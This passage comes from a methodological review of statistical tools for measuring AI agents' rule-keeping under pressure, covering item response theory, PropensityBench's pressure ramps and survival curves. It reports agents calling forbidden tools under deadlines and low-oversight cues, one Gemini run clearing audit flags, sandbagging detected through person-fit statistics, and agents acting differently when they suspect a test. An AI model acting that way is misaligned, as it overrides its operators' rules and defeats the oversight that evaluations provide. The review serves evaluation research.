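2. Keep the items fixed and find the best θ for each agent. An agent that held in 7 of 10 Rasch items of difficulty 0, for example, gets θ = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.
3. Keep the agents fixed and find the best difficulty and discrimination for each item.
4. Shift and rescale everything to the chosen zero point and unit, then repeat from step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

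An agent that follows its rules in every situation has no finite estimate, because a higher θ always makes its perfect record more probable. Its threshold is censored, just as the LD50 is when every rat survives the top dose. Researchers usually add a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. The prior keeps the estimate finite, but the reported resistance of the safest agents depends partly on that assumption.

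### Item information and adaptive testing

An agent that almost always holds in a situation, or almost never does, reveals little about its exact resistance there. The information that an item provides about θ is:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

P is the probability of holding. For a Rasch item, the information is 0.25 when the difficulty matches the agent's resistance, 0.105 when the two are 2 units apart, and 0.018 when they are 4 units apart. The standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 well-matched items, 38 items that are 2 units too easy, or 227 that are 4 units too easy. High discrimination helps only when the item's difficulty is close to the agent's resistance. When they are 2 units apart, an item with a = 2 provides less information (0.07) than one with a = 1 (0.105).

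In computerized adaptive testing, a program starts with an estimate of the agent's resistance, θ, gives the agent the most informative item at that value, updates the estimate from the response, and repeats. Suppose every item has a = 1 and the tester starts with a standard normal prior. The agent first gets an item with b = 0 and follows its rule, which raises the estimate to 0.40. It then gets an item with b = 0.40 and breaks its rule, which lowers the estimate to 0.07, so the next item has b close to 0.07.

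An adaptive test resembles the up-and-down procedure, except that the step size depends on all the results so far. It differs from a ramp test because each item is a fresh run, even though the pressure may rise during the test. The tester needs to know the items' difficulties in advance, so many other agents must already have taken the whole test.

### Splitting difficulty into its ingredients

A difficulty of 3 does not reveal which features made the situation hard. The linear logistic test model, which Fischer developed as an extension of the Rasch model, breaks difficulty down. *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model* gives its formula:

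bᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼηⱼ + c

For a maths problem, ηⱼ is the difficulty that mental operation j contributes, qᵢⱼ is its weight in problem i (often the number of times it occurs), and c is a constant. Researchers also use the model for visible features of an item, as *Mental Rotation Performance* does for puzzles about rotated shapes.

For agents, the ingredients can be kinds and levels of pressure. Suppose a situation without pressure has a difficulty of −3, a deadline adds 1.5 and a threat adds 2. An agent with θ = 1 would then behave as follows:

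| Situation | Difficulty | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | −3 | 2% |
| Deadline | −1.5 | 8% |
| Threat | −1 | 12% |
| Deadline and threat | 0.5 | 38% |

The contributions add on the difficulty scale and so multiply the odds of a violation, by about 4.5 for the deadline, 7.4 for the threat and 33 for both. If the agent actually failed 70% of the time under both, the combination would have a difficulty of about 1.85, and the model would need an interaction term of 1.35.

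Each level of a pressure can have its own contribution, so the steps between levels don't have to be equal. A deadline might add 0.2 when it is a week away, 0.5 when it is a day away and 1.5 when it is an hour away. The model can also predict untested combinations. Four kinds of pressure, each absent or at one of three levels, make 256 combinations, but the model has only 12 contributions and a constant to estimate.

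Two stories with the same pressures will rarely be equally hard. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* also fits a version of the model with an error term for each item, which accounts for difficulty that the listed features don't explain. If those errors are large when the model is fitted to agents' results, the list of pressures is missing something important.

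### Applications to safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest item response study of AI safety tests so far. It collected answers from 192 language models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Each item was a single prompt, such as a harmful request, a harmless request that looks harmful, or a question that invites a common falsehood, and each model answered it once. Within every benchmark, the most discriminating items discriminated roughly ten times as strongly as the least discriminating ones, so the researchers chose the two-parameter model over the Rasch model.

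They also tried adding a floor and a ceiling on the probability, the two limits in the longer failure curve. By a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, adding one limit improved the fit on only one benchmark, and adding both improved it on none. However, with about 170 models per benchmark, the most complex fits did not converge properly, so these results are only weak evidence that agents have no baseline failure rate.

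The results do not support a single safety score. One underlying trait explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities. Three traits, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, together explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, or on a similar benchmark tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A model can therefore raise its score on harmful requests by refusing more of everything.

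On three of the eight benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the scores with 18–34% less error than ten random items, at 1–3% of the cost of the full test. But by 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found similar reductions in test length on six benchmarks with between 29 and 82 models each. They measured how well a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten models left out of the calibration. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 gave an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. But adaptive selection did no better than random selection on HarmBench, and it did worse on SafetyBench, where about 556 random items brought the correlation to 0.90 and 3,000 adaptive items did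 not.

Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that item response theory can separate models whose raw scores are all close to perfect. On a set of 1,000 red-team prompts (written by people to provoke harmful answers), 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The highest estimates depend on very few answers. A model that scores 0.957 gave 43 unsafe answers, while one that scores 0.999 gave only one. If the better model had given three unsafe answers instead of one, its log odds of a safe answer would have fallen by 1.1. Harder prompts would separate such models more reliably.

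Takayama and Shimizu studied how to use more than a yes or no from each model. For some models, testers can see the probability assigned to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The fractional-response model treats this probability as a partial success, so 0.8 counts as eight tenths of a correct answer, and combines it with ordinary right-or-wrong results. In simulations that started with right-or-wrong answers from 100 models, adding probabilities from 50 models made the item estimates slightly more accurate than adding right-or-wrong answers from another 100. On a general knowledge exam, the two kinds of record tended to give different ability estimates for the same model, so mixing them requires care. The formula also accepts repeated yes-or-no trials, so agent testers could enter "held in 34 of 50 runs" in a single cell of the table.

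### Checking whether an agent fits the pattern

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given their estimated ability. In human exams, a candidate who fails easy questions and passes hard ones may have cheated or stopped paying attention. The usual statistic is:

l_z = (ℓ − E[ℓ]) / SD[ℓ]

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the observed answers, and E[ℓ] and SD[ℓ] are the mean and standard deviation ℓ would have if the model were right.

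Suppose earlier tests of many other agents put pressure levels 1 to 5 at difficulties 1 to 5. The Rasch model then gives both Agent A and Agent B a resistance of about 5.9 and predicts failure rates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 13% and 29%. This threshold is wrong for both agents, since Agent B fails half the time at level 5 and Agent A is unaffected by pressure. The l_z statistic does distinguish them. It is about −5.6 for Agent A, which gives way under mild pressure far more often than predicted, and about +2.7 for Agent B, whose violations are concentrated at the top level more than chance would explain.

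Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person-fit to look for sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently during a test to give a false picture of itself. In a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation), they told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction covered every item in some runs, and in others only the model's weakest category of harm or prompts with a trigger phrase. Person-fit flagged 90% of about 30 runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

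It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary model that is more careful. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs. The researchers had instructed the models to sandbag, and they do not claim that the checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

A low l_z would be a useful warning in a pressure test. It could mean that the agent recognises extreme pressure as a sign of a test, so it follows its rules there but breaks them in milder, more believable situations.

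### Which of these studies vary the pressure

The items in all three applications differ in difficulty, but none of them includes the same situation written at several levels of pressure. The models also answered questions instead of carrying out tasks with tools. Spagliardi and colleagues list tests of agents as future work.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues come closest. They gave twelve models seven system prompts for each of four tendencies, ranging from an extreme push in one direction (−3) to an extreme push in the other (+3). Their model of success has a lower and an upper limit:

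P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

A model does well when its tendency θ lies between l and u, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. If u is infinite, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model. That simpler version fits rule-keeping, since more resistance never causes a violation.

The estimated tendency usually followed the prompts. Its correlation with the strength of the push was at least 0.9 in 37 of 48 combinations of model and tendency, but only 0.12 for one model's introversion. The push in this experiment changes θ, while pressure in the linear logistic test model changes b. Only θ − b enters the probability, so the two descriptions are equivalent if a given pressure affects every agent equally. The models that resisted the prompts suggest that pressure affects agents unequally. But no rule forbade the tendencies the prompts asked for, so following the prompts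 was not a violation.

### Few models, many of them related

AI tests have tens or hundreds of test-takers, far fewer than the thousands that human tests often have. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares four estimation methods on tests simulated under 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. The classical methods sometimes became too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution.

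Priors make estimates of item discrimination more consistent across models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items, and re-estimated those items' discrimination on the other half. On one benchmark, the items kept 28% of their estimated discrimination without priors and 68% with them.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that difficulties estimated from 12 models stayed stable when any one model was left out. This is a lenient check, because each new estimate still uses 11 of the same 12 models. Cong and colleagues split their 17 graders into separate halves, and the difficulties from the two halves correlated at 0.79. When they split the student answers instead, the graders' abilities correlated above 0.99. A pressure scale needs accurate difficulties, which are harder to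 estimate than abilities because each difficulty is based on only a few models, while each ability is based on many items.

Many models are also closely related. Of the 192 models in the largest study, 36 came from Alibaba, most of them versions of its Qwen model, so Finney's warning about insects from a single brood applies to them too. Running each model more often doesn't solve this because, as Takayama and Shimizu note, repeated queries reduce noise but don't add respondents.

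Another option is to set difficulties without using the models' results. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had a language model rate each item against a written rubric. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* proposes a generic set of such rubrics, because separate rubrics for each problem would produce profiles that cannot be compared. Difficulties set this way do not depend on a particular group of models, but they may not match what agents find hard.

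### More than one kind of resistance

If one agent resists deadlines but obeys anyone who claims authority, and another does the opposite, no single ranking of situations by difficulty can fit both. The safety benchmarks already show this problem with far simpler tests. One remedy is to estimate each agent's resistance to each kind of pressure separately. This keeps each scale meaningful but doesn't settle how to link the scales.

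In multidimensional item response theory, several traits contribute to each answer. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes traits that can compensate for each other, such as the abilities to recognise a person by face and by voice. Similarly, an agent could keep a rule under pressure because it respects the rule or because it suspects a test. Either would raise its score, but suspecting a test might not stop it from breaking the rule in real use.

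### Situations that share a story

The estimation methods multiply the probabilities of separate answers, which assumes that the answers are independent once the agent's resistance is known. Five versions of one story at different pressure levels would probably break this assumption. If an agent misunderstands the story, it may fail all five for the same reason, and a tester who counts them as five separate pieces of evidence will be overconfident.

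Cong and colleagues faced the same problem, because many of their student answers responded to the same question. They added a term for each combination of grader and question:

P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ + uᵢₜ)

Here uᵢₜ is how much better or worse grader i does on question t than its overall ability predicts. For agents, t would be the story. Estimating this term requires several items per story, which a test with five pressure levels already provides.

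Items in a ramp test are not independent. *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning* extends the linear logistic test model with terms for what people learn during a test. Similar terms could represent an agent becoming more compliant or more suspicious with each demand.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a threshold on a scale that does have a natural unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a task's difficulty is the time that skilled people need to complete it. The probability that a model succeeds is:

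P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human working time, β is the model's own slope, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The paper describes this method as an inversion of item response theory, because it predicts performance from a measured stand-in for difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the results. The method can therefore place a single model on the scale without testing many others.

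A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7 for each doubling of task length would succeed on 33% of four-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, and would reach 99% only on tasks of just over a minute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

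The top of the scale is also hard to measure. METR (2026) reported in January that even its updated set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not complete. The threshold also depends on what counts as success, since METR found that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

Equal steps in a natural unit are not guaranteed to be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost linearly with the logarithm elsewhere. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to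 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some pressures also have natural units, such as the hours left before a deadline or the money at stake. Testers would need to check in the same way whether each halving of the time or doubling of the money makes a rule harder to keep by the same amount.

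## Experiments that raise the pressure within one run

Ramp tests need fewer runs, because a single run covers the whole range of pressure. But the pressure rises as the run gets longer, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the run's length.

### Milgram's ladder of shocks

The best-known ramp test is a Yale University experiment on 40 men aged 20 to 50, which the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported in 1963. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, 15 volts stronger each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the learner made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall, and then stopped answering. If the volunteer wanted to stop, the experimenter used up to four prepared replies, such as "The experiment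 requires that you continue."

Nobody stopped before 300 volts. The volunteers' last shocks were:

| Last shock (volts) | 300 | 315 | 330 | 345 | 360 | 375 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 26 |

The 26 men who went all the way to 450 volts are the equivalent of censored runs. The 14 who stopped did so at an average of 321 volts. That average is a badly misleading summary of the whole group because 65% of the men never stopped.

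In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer reanalysed eight of Milgram's experiments in which the learner complained aloud. Volunteers were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be let out. In the 1963 version, nine of the 14 who stopped did so when the learner first pounded on the wall or one step later. The volunteers seem to have reacted more to the learner's protests than to the voltage, so equal increases in voltage did not add equally to their reasons to stop.

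*PAVE* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 played the volunteers in Milgram's test and gave escalating shocks, as people had. The models were imitating people in a famous experiment, so the result may only reflect descriptions of it in their training data. Under pressure, newer models don't always change their answers in the same direction as people. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), AI agents doing audit work changed their estimates when a senior partner challenged them without giving evidence. People in comparable studies moved towards approving the accounts, but the GPT-6 models and Claude Opus moved only towards more cautious estimates.

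### How PropensityBench builds up the pressure

PropensityBench applies a ladder of pressure to AI agents in 979 scenarios. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which includes an agent copying itself or acquiring resources without permission. Sehwag and colleagues cross each scenario with six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks. A run goes as follows:

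1. The agent receives a role, a task and a set of tools. Its instructions say that the forbidden tool would complete the task, and they warn of severe consequences if the agent uses it.
2. The agent collects the information that the safe tool needs and calls the safe tool, which always returns an error. The simulation tells the agent that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so that it does not waste time on debugging.
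3. The agent has up to 12 turns without any pressure. This is level 0.
4. The first pressure message arrives, and the agent has up to 12 more turns. Eleven stronger messages follow in the same way. If the agent gives up on the task, the next message arrives at once.
5. The run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool, or after level 12.

A run can last 156 turns, and the agent sees its whole history throughout. The agent behaves correctly if it leaves the task undone. An agent that refuses at level 3 still receives nine more messages, much as Milgram's volunteers heard the experimenter's prepared replies.

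Each kind of pressure has five components, and each component has 11 written levels, from 0 (no pressure) to 10 (catastrophe). The tests use levels 1 to 9. The table shows one component of each kind.

| Kind of pressure | Example component | Level 1 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Operational loss from delay | Under 5% | Over 95% |
| Money | Loss of revenue | 1–5% | Over 95% |
| Self-preservation | Risk that the agent is replaced | 1–10% | 85–99% |
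| Power | Share of the organisation the agent would control | Under 5% | 99.9% |
| Scarce resources | Processing capacity left | 95–99% | Under 1% |
| Low oversight | Chance of being caught | 90–99% | 0.01% |

Sehwag and colleagues label the last kind "Evaluation Awareness", a term that usually means an agent's recognition that it is probably being tested.

Whichever of the six kinds of pressure a message applies, it also includes a deadline, which shrinks from more than six months at level 1 to less than an hour at level 9. The sender's rank also rises, from an automated notification to a board member. A language model writes each message to fit the required component levels and rank.

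In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash played a cryptography specialist who had to complete a security audit. An early message gave it about seven weeks and put the chance of detecting unauthorised actions at 60%. A later message from a regional manager gave it 96 hours and put the chance of detection at about 9%. The agent wrote that the safe path was blocked and the pressure was overwhelming, and it used the forbidden tool to clear the audit flags.

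### Failure rates at the start and the end

Averaged over twelve models, the failure rate was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% by the end of the ramp. The averages hide very large differences. Four models had almost the same baseline failure rate but ended far apart:

| Model | Failed before any pressure | Failed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% |
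| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |

A test without pressure would have rated these four models as about equally safe.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The leaderboard Sehwag and colleagues published with the benchmark lists the same twelve models and was last updated on 25 November 2025.

The final failure rate of 46.9% in *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) includes every run in which the agent used the forbidden tool at any level, including level 0, although the paper describes it as the score under maximum pressure. On average, 35% of a model's failures came before the first pressure message. An agent that started a new run at level 12 could fail more or less often than 46.9% of the time.

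The name of the forbidden tool mattered almost as much as the pressure. In one scenario, Sehwag and colleagues renamed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" as "enable_direct_log_access_mode" and left its function and the warnings unchanged. Harmless-sounding names like this raised the average final failure rate from 46.9% to 64.2%. The rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but by less than one percentage point for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool, so few of the violations can have happened because a model didn't know the rule.

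In the published tables, a harmless name multiplied Claude Sonnet 4's odds of a violation by about 7 before any pressure and by about 6 over the full ramp. Throughout the ramp, the name made the model more likely to fail, but it did not make the model much more sensitive to pressure. For GPT-4o, the factor was about 5 before any pressure and about 2 over the full ramp.

The six kinds of pressure produced similar average failure rates, from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for money. Individual models varied more. GPT-4o, for example, failed in 35.7% of runs with threats to its own survival and in 55.2% with low oversight. The similar averages could mean that all six kinds are about equally effective, or that much of the effect comes from the deadline, the senior senders and the safe tool that never works, which all six share.

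### Why the "Resilience" score misleads

Sehwag and colleagues summarise how much pressure a model withstands with a "Resilience" score, the average level at which it failed. The score covers only runs that ended in a violation, so it leaves out 54% of GPT-4o's runs and 88% of Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-4o's higher score, 5.8 against 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, therefore doesn't show that it withstands more pressure. The 321-volt average for Milgram's volunteers has the same flaw.

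We can include the missing runs by using the benchmark's tables, which give the share of each model's failures that had happened by each level. Claude Sonnet 4 failed in 12.2% of its runs, and 59.9% of those failures had happened by level 1, so about 7% of all its runs had failed by then. GPT-4o failed in 46.1% of its runs, and 30.8% of those failures had happened by level 1, or about 14% of all its runs.

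These estimates are approximate, because the total failure rate gives the four subject areas equal weight and the shares are averages over the kinds of pressure. For level 0, the same calculation comes within 1.2 percentage points of the published baselines for all twelve models. Averaging the failure levels from the shares gives a Resilience of 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, which is close to the published score, and 5.0 for GPT-4o, which is well below it. The difference in weighting probably explains the gap.

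| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published Resilience | 1.8 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Failed by level 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 37% |
| Failed by level 1 | 7% | 14% | 31% | 58% |
| Failed by level 2 | 9% | 16% | 51% | 69% |
| Failed by level 4 | 11% | 22% | 71% | 77% |
| Failed by level 12 | 12% | 46% | 78% | 79% |
| Median breaking level | Not reached | Not reached | 2 | 1 |

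By each pressure level from 1 to 12, Claude Sonnet 4 had failed in a smaller share of its runs than GPT-4o. Its Resilience score is low only because its few failures came early. Sehwag and colleagues write that its safety breaks down at low pressure, but they base this on curves that show what share of each model's failures had occurred by each level. These curves reach 100% for every model, whether it failed in 12% of its runs or 79%.

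The median breaking level is the pressure level by which half of a model's runs have failed. Six of the twelve models never reached it. Qwen 3 8B had passed it before the first pressure message, with a baseline failure rate of 57.8%.

### Survival curves

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their remedy is to plot the share of patients who have survived up to each point in time. For an agent, the survival curve S(t) is the share of runs that have got past level t without a violation. Every run counts, including those that never fail. The usual estimate, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, is given in *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026):

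S(t) = Π (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), over all levels j up to t

Here dⱼ is the number of runs that fail at level j, and nⱼ is the number still going just before that level. In PropensityBench every censored run lasts until level 12, so the formula gives one minus the share of runs that have failed.

The formula is more useful when some runs break off early. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail at level 1, and then a software fault stops 20 of the others. Seven of the remaining 70 fail at level 2. The estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Counting the interrupted runs as successes would give 83%, and dropping them from the start would give about 79%. The method assumes that the interrupted runs would have failed at the same rate as the rest. That is reasonable for a random fault but not for an agent that stops because it has refused the task, since that agent is probably less likely to break the rule later.

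The area under the survival curve, called the restricted mean survival time, is a fairer single number than Resilience. For PropensityBench, adding up S(1) to S(12) gives the average number of pressure messages a model withstood, counting a run that never failed as 12. By the same approximation as before, the average is 10.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.4 for GPT-4o, 3.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Resilience, by contrast, ranks Claude Sonnet 4 below Gemini 2.0 Flash.

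Several teams already use survival methods on language models. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) measures how many simulated minutes an agent waits before it "eats the marshmallow" and reports survival curves with 95% confidence intervals. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) follows models through about eight rounds of adversarial conversation. Median survival was 4.2 rounds in high-risk conversations, while most low-risk ones were still consistent near the end. But the study classified conversations as high or low risk by how far the model's answers had drifted during those same conversations, so the gap shows that drift is associated with failure without measuring the effect of a given amount of pressure.

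### Pressure rises together with time

An agent at level 8 of PropensityBench faces more pressure than at level 1, but it has also been through more turns, may have seen more errors from the safe tool, and has had seven more chances to break the rule. The effects of earlier levels can carry over, as in an engineer's step-stress test.

The extra chances alone could account for GPT-4o's final failure rate, since an agent with a constant 4.6% chance of a violation at each level would have failed in 46% of runs after 13 levels. To see whether pressure adds anything, one needs the hazard, the share of the runs still going at each level that fail there. For GPT-4o, the published shares give roughly these hazards:

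| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 4% | 11% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The hazard jumps at the first message and shows no upward trend after level 4, even though the deadline keeps getting tighter and the senders more senior. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it is 26% to 29% at levels 1 to 3, then falls to about 6% at level 6.

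Extra pressure can have an effect even when the hazard is flat or falling. Scenarios in which the agent readily breaks its rules drop out first, so the later levels contain mostly scenarios in which it resists. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of failing at every level in half of the scenarios and a 1% chance in the rest. Its overall hazard falls from 15.5% at the first level to about 5% at the sixth, although the chance of failure within each scenario stays the same. If pressure did make failure more likely within scenarios, that increase could offset the decline and leave the overall hazard flat.

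The jump at level 1 is harder to attribute to pressure. The first message is the mildest of the twelve. It comes from an automated system or a junior employee, and the deadline is more than six months away. Yet it accounts for 23% of failures on average, more than any later message. Perhaps any message that returns the agent to an unfinished task would have a similar effect.

The later messages provide a partial test. Messages 7, 9 and 11 raise the components and keep the sender's rank the same, while messages 8, 10 and 12 raise the rank and keep the components the same. On average, GPT-4o gave way in about 5.0% of the remaining runs at each of the first three messages and 3.6% at each of the other three. This suggests that stronger content has some effect. But the model still sometimes gave way when only the sender had changed, and the data don't separate the effect of the sender's rank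 from the effect of being asked again.

Sehwag and colleagues report that, for some models, more than 90% of violations came immediately after a pressure message, which they offer as evidence that the messages matter. One of those models, Qwen 3 8B, committed about three quarters of its violations at level 0, before any pressure message, so the percentage can't cover all of its violations. Even a correct figure would not distinguish the effect of the pressure in a message from the effect of receiving any message.

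Repeated failure of the safe tool probably matters more for some models than for others. In runs that ended in a violation, Llama 3.1 70B had tried the safe tool 4.8 times on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried it only 1.5 times, too few for a long series of errors to explain its violations.

An agent's own explanation does not establish what caused a violation. Sehwag and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons that agents gave for their violations, and many agents cited the pressure. But the agent in the audit example mentioned the deadline, the low risk of detection and the blocked path together. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with a different kind of pressure, such as a larger menu of tools. Its detailed failure records were no more reliable than a simple count of tool calls for identifying which pressure the researchers had applied.

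The agent may also become more suspicious that it is being tested as the pressure rises. A message from a board member that gives the agent less than an hour and mentions a 0.01% chance of being caught is unlike an ordinary work request. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) notes that models can reason about being evaluated and may behave differently when they do. It contrasts PropensityBench, which uses high-stakes scenarios and stand-in dangerous tools, with its own method of adding controlled pressure to ordinary tasks. If suspicion makes an agent more careful, results at the highest pressure levels will underestimate the effect of believable pressure.

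### Controls that would separate the two

The simplest control is a run of the same length in which the pressure stays constant. PropensityBench already has most of what this control would need. Its scenarios include neutral messages, and Sehwag and colleagues note that changing the schedule could produce sustained high pressure or a sawtooth pattern. However, their main results come only from runs in which the pressure rises.

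Four schedules would answer most of the questions, with the safe tool failing in all of them:

| Schedule | Messages | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Twelve messages without pressure | Shows the effect of time, errors and being asked again |
| Rising | Levels 1 to 12 | Shows the effect of pressure when compared with neutral runs at the same round |
| High | Level 12 every time | Shows whether strong pressure needs a build-up |
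| Falling | Levels 12 to 1 | Shows whether the order matters |

A further set of neutral runs in which the safe tool works would show how much the errors contribute.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) includes a small example of this kind of comparison. In its low-pressure case, the agent searches the permitted rail routes, finds that the goal is impossible and refuses. The impossible goal alone did not make the agent break its rule in this case, but a single example cannot show how often this happens.

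Testers can analyse several schedules together with a hazard model. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses one for agents that choose at each step whether to defer or make a claim, and it treats those that never claim as censored. With the pressure level as the condition of interest, the model is:

ln(hₜ/(1 − hₜ)) = αₜ + βxₜ

Here hₜ is the hazard at round t, αₜ is the effect of the round itself, xₜ is the pressure level and β is the effect of one more level. The model cannot separate α from β if every run follows the same ramp. Suppose the log odds of a violation at round 5 are −2, and every run is at level 5 by then. Pressure might have no effect, with α₅ = −2 and β = 0, or a large one, with α₅ = −4.5 and β = 0.5. Both pairs of values give log odds of −2, and more runs on the same schedule would not show which is right.

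A second, neutral schedule removes the ambiguity. If 12% of the remaining runs fail at round 6 of the rising schedule and 4% at round 6 of the neutral one, the pressure has multiplied the odds of a violation by about 3.3. This comparison would still make the effect of pressure look too small, because the rising schedule will have removed more of the easily broken scenarios by then. Comparing high-pressure and neutral runs at the first round avoids this problem, because no runs have dropped out yet.

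### Adversarial Moral Stress Testing

Jamshidi and colleagues apply increasing pressure to three chat models, GPT-4o, LLaMA-3-8B and DeepSeek-v3, which give advice but do not use tools. They use five "stressors": time pressure, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception and conflict of interest. Each later round of the conversation adds another stressor. A second language model rewrites a harmless question to include them. For example, it changes a question about settling a workplace dispute fairly so that the person asking has five minutes to decide, is a close friend of the colleague involved and has a manager who expects them to take the friend's side.

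Pressure here means the number and mix of stressors, and no stressor is tested at different strengths. Jamshidi and colleagues vary the order, so a given stressor does not always appear in the same round. This helps separate a stressor's effect from the effect of its position, but the total number of stressors still rises with every round.

There is no single forbidden act in these conversations. Software scores each answer for toxic wording, unsafe advice, refusal phrases and signs of reasoning, and combines the scores into a vector m. The drift between two rounds is the distance between their vectors:

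Δₜ = ‖m(yₜ₊₁) − m(yₜ)‖

Drift measures how much the answers change, but not whether they get worse. If the score for unsafe advice falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the drift is 0.3, the same as if it had risen from 0.1 to 0.4, so a model that starts to refuse dangerous requests also drifts. The total drift over a conversation is a sum of distances, so it can never fall. Jamshidi and colleagues report that deviation built up fastest in DeepSeek-v3 and slowest in LLaMA-3-8B, but growing drift alone would not show that a model had become less ethical.

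Higher scores on a separate "robustness index" do indicate more robust behavior. The index is calculated by subtracting a harmful-content score from 1 and adding a refusal score, with a minimum of 0. An unnecessary refusal therefore raises it as much as a justified one. The paper's example doesn't follow this formula. With a harm score of 0.09 and a refusal score of 0.32, the index should be 1.23, but the example gives 0.91, which leaves out the refusal score.

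Jamshidi and colleagues claim to find a "robustness cliff". They divide the answers into three groups by their robustness before the stress. Answers that began below about 0.4 ended near the bottom of the scale, those above about 0.7 stayed stable, and the middle group was mixed. This threshold is in initial robustness and does not measure how much pressure a model can take. It may help testers predict which answers are fragile. But answers that start near the bottom would probably end there even if stress lowered every score by a similar amount.

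Jamshidi and colleagues also write that several models deteriorate suddenly at high stress, which would be a cliff in pressure, but they give no figures that could be used to locate it. In the April 2026 version of the paper, seven results tables, including the one on how robustness declines with stress, contain symbols such as μ and σ in place of numbers. Two of the tables that do have numbers rank three models in opposite orders. One gives average robustness under adversarial conditions as 0.62 for LLaMA-3-8B, 0.48 for DeepSeek-v3 and 0.46 for GPT-4o. The other gives their average robustness after stress as 0.54, 0.68 and 0.93, respectively.

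## Experiments that compare separate runs at different pressure

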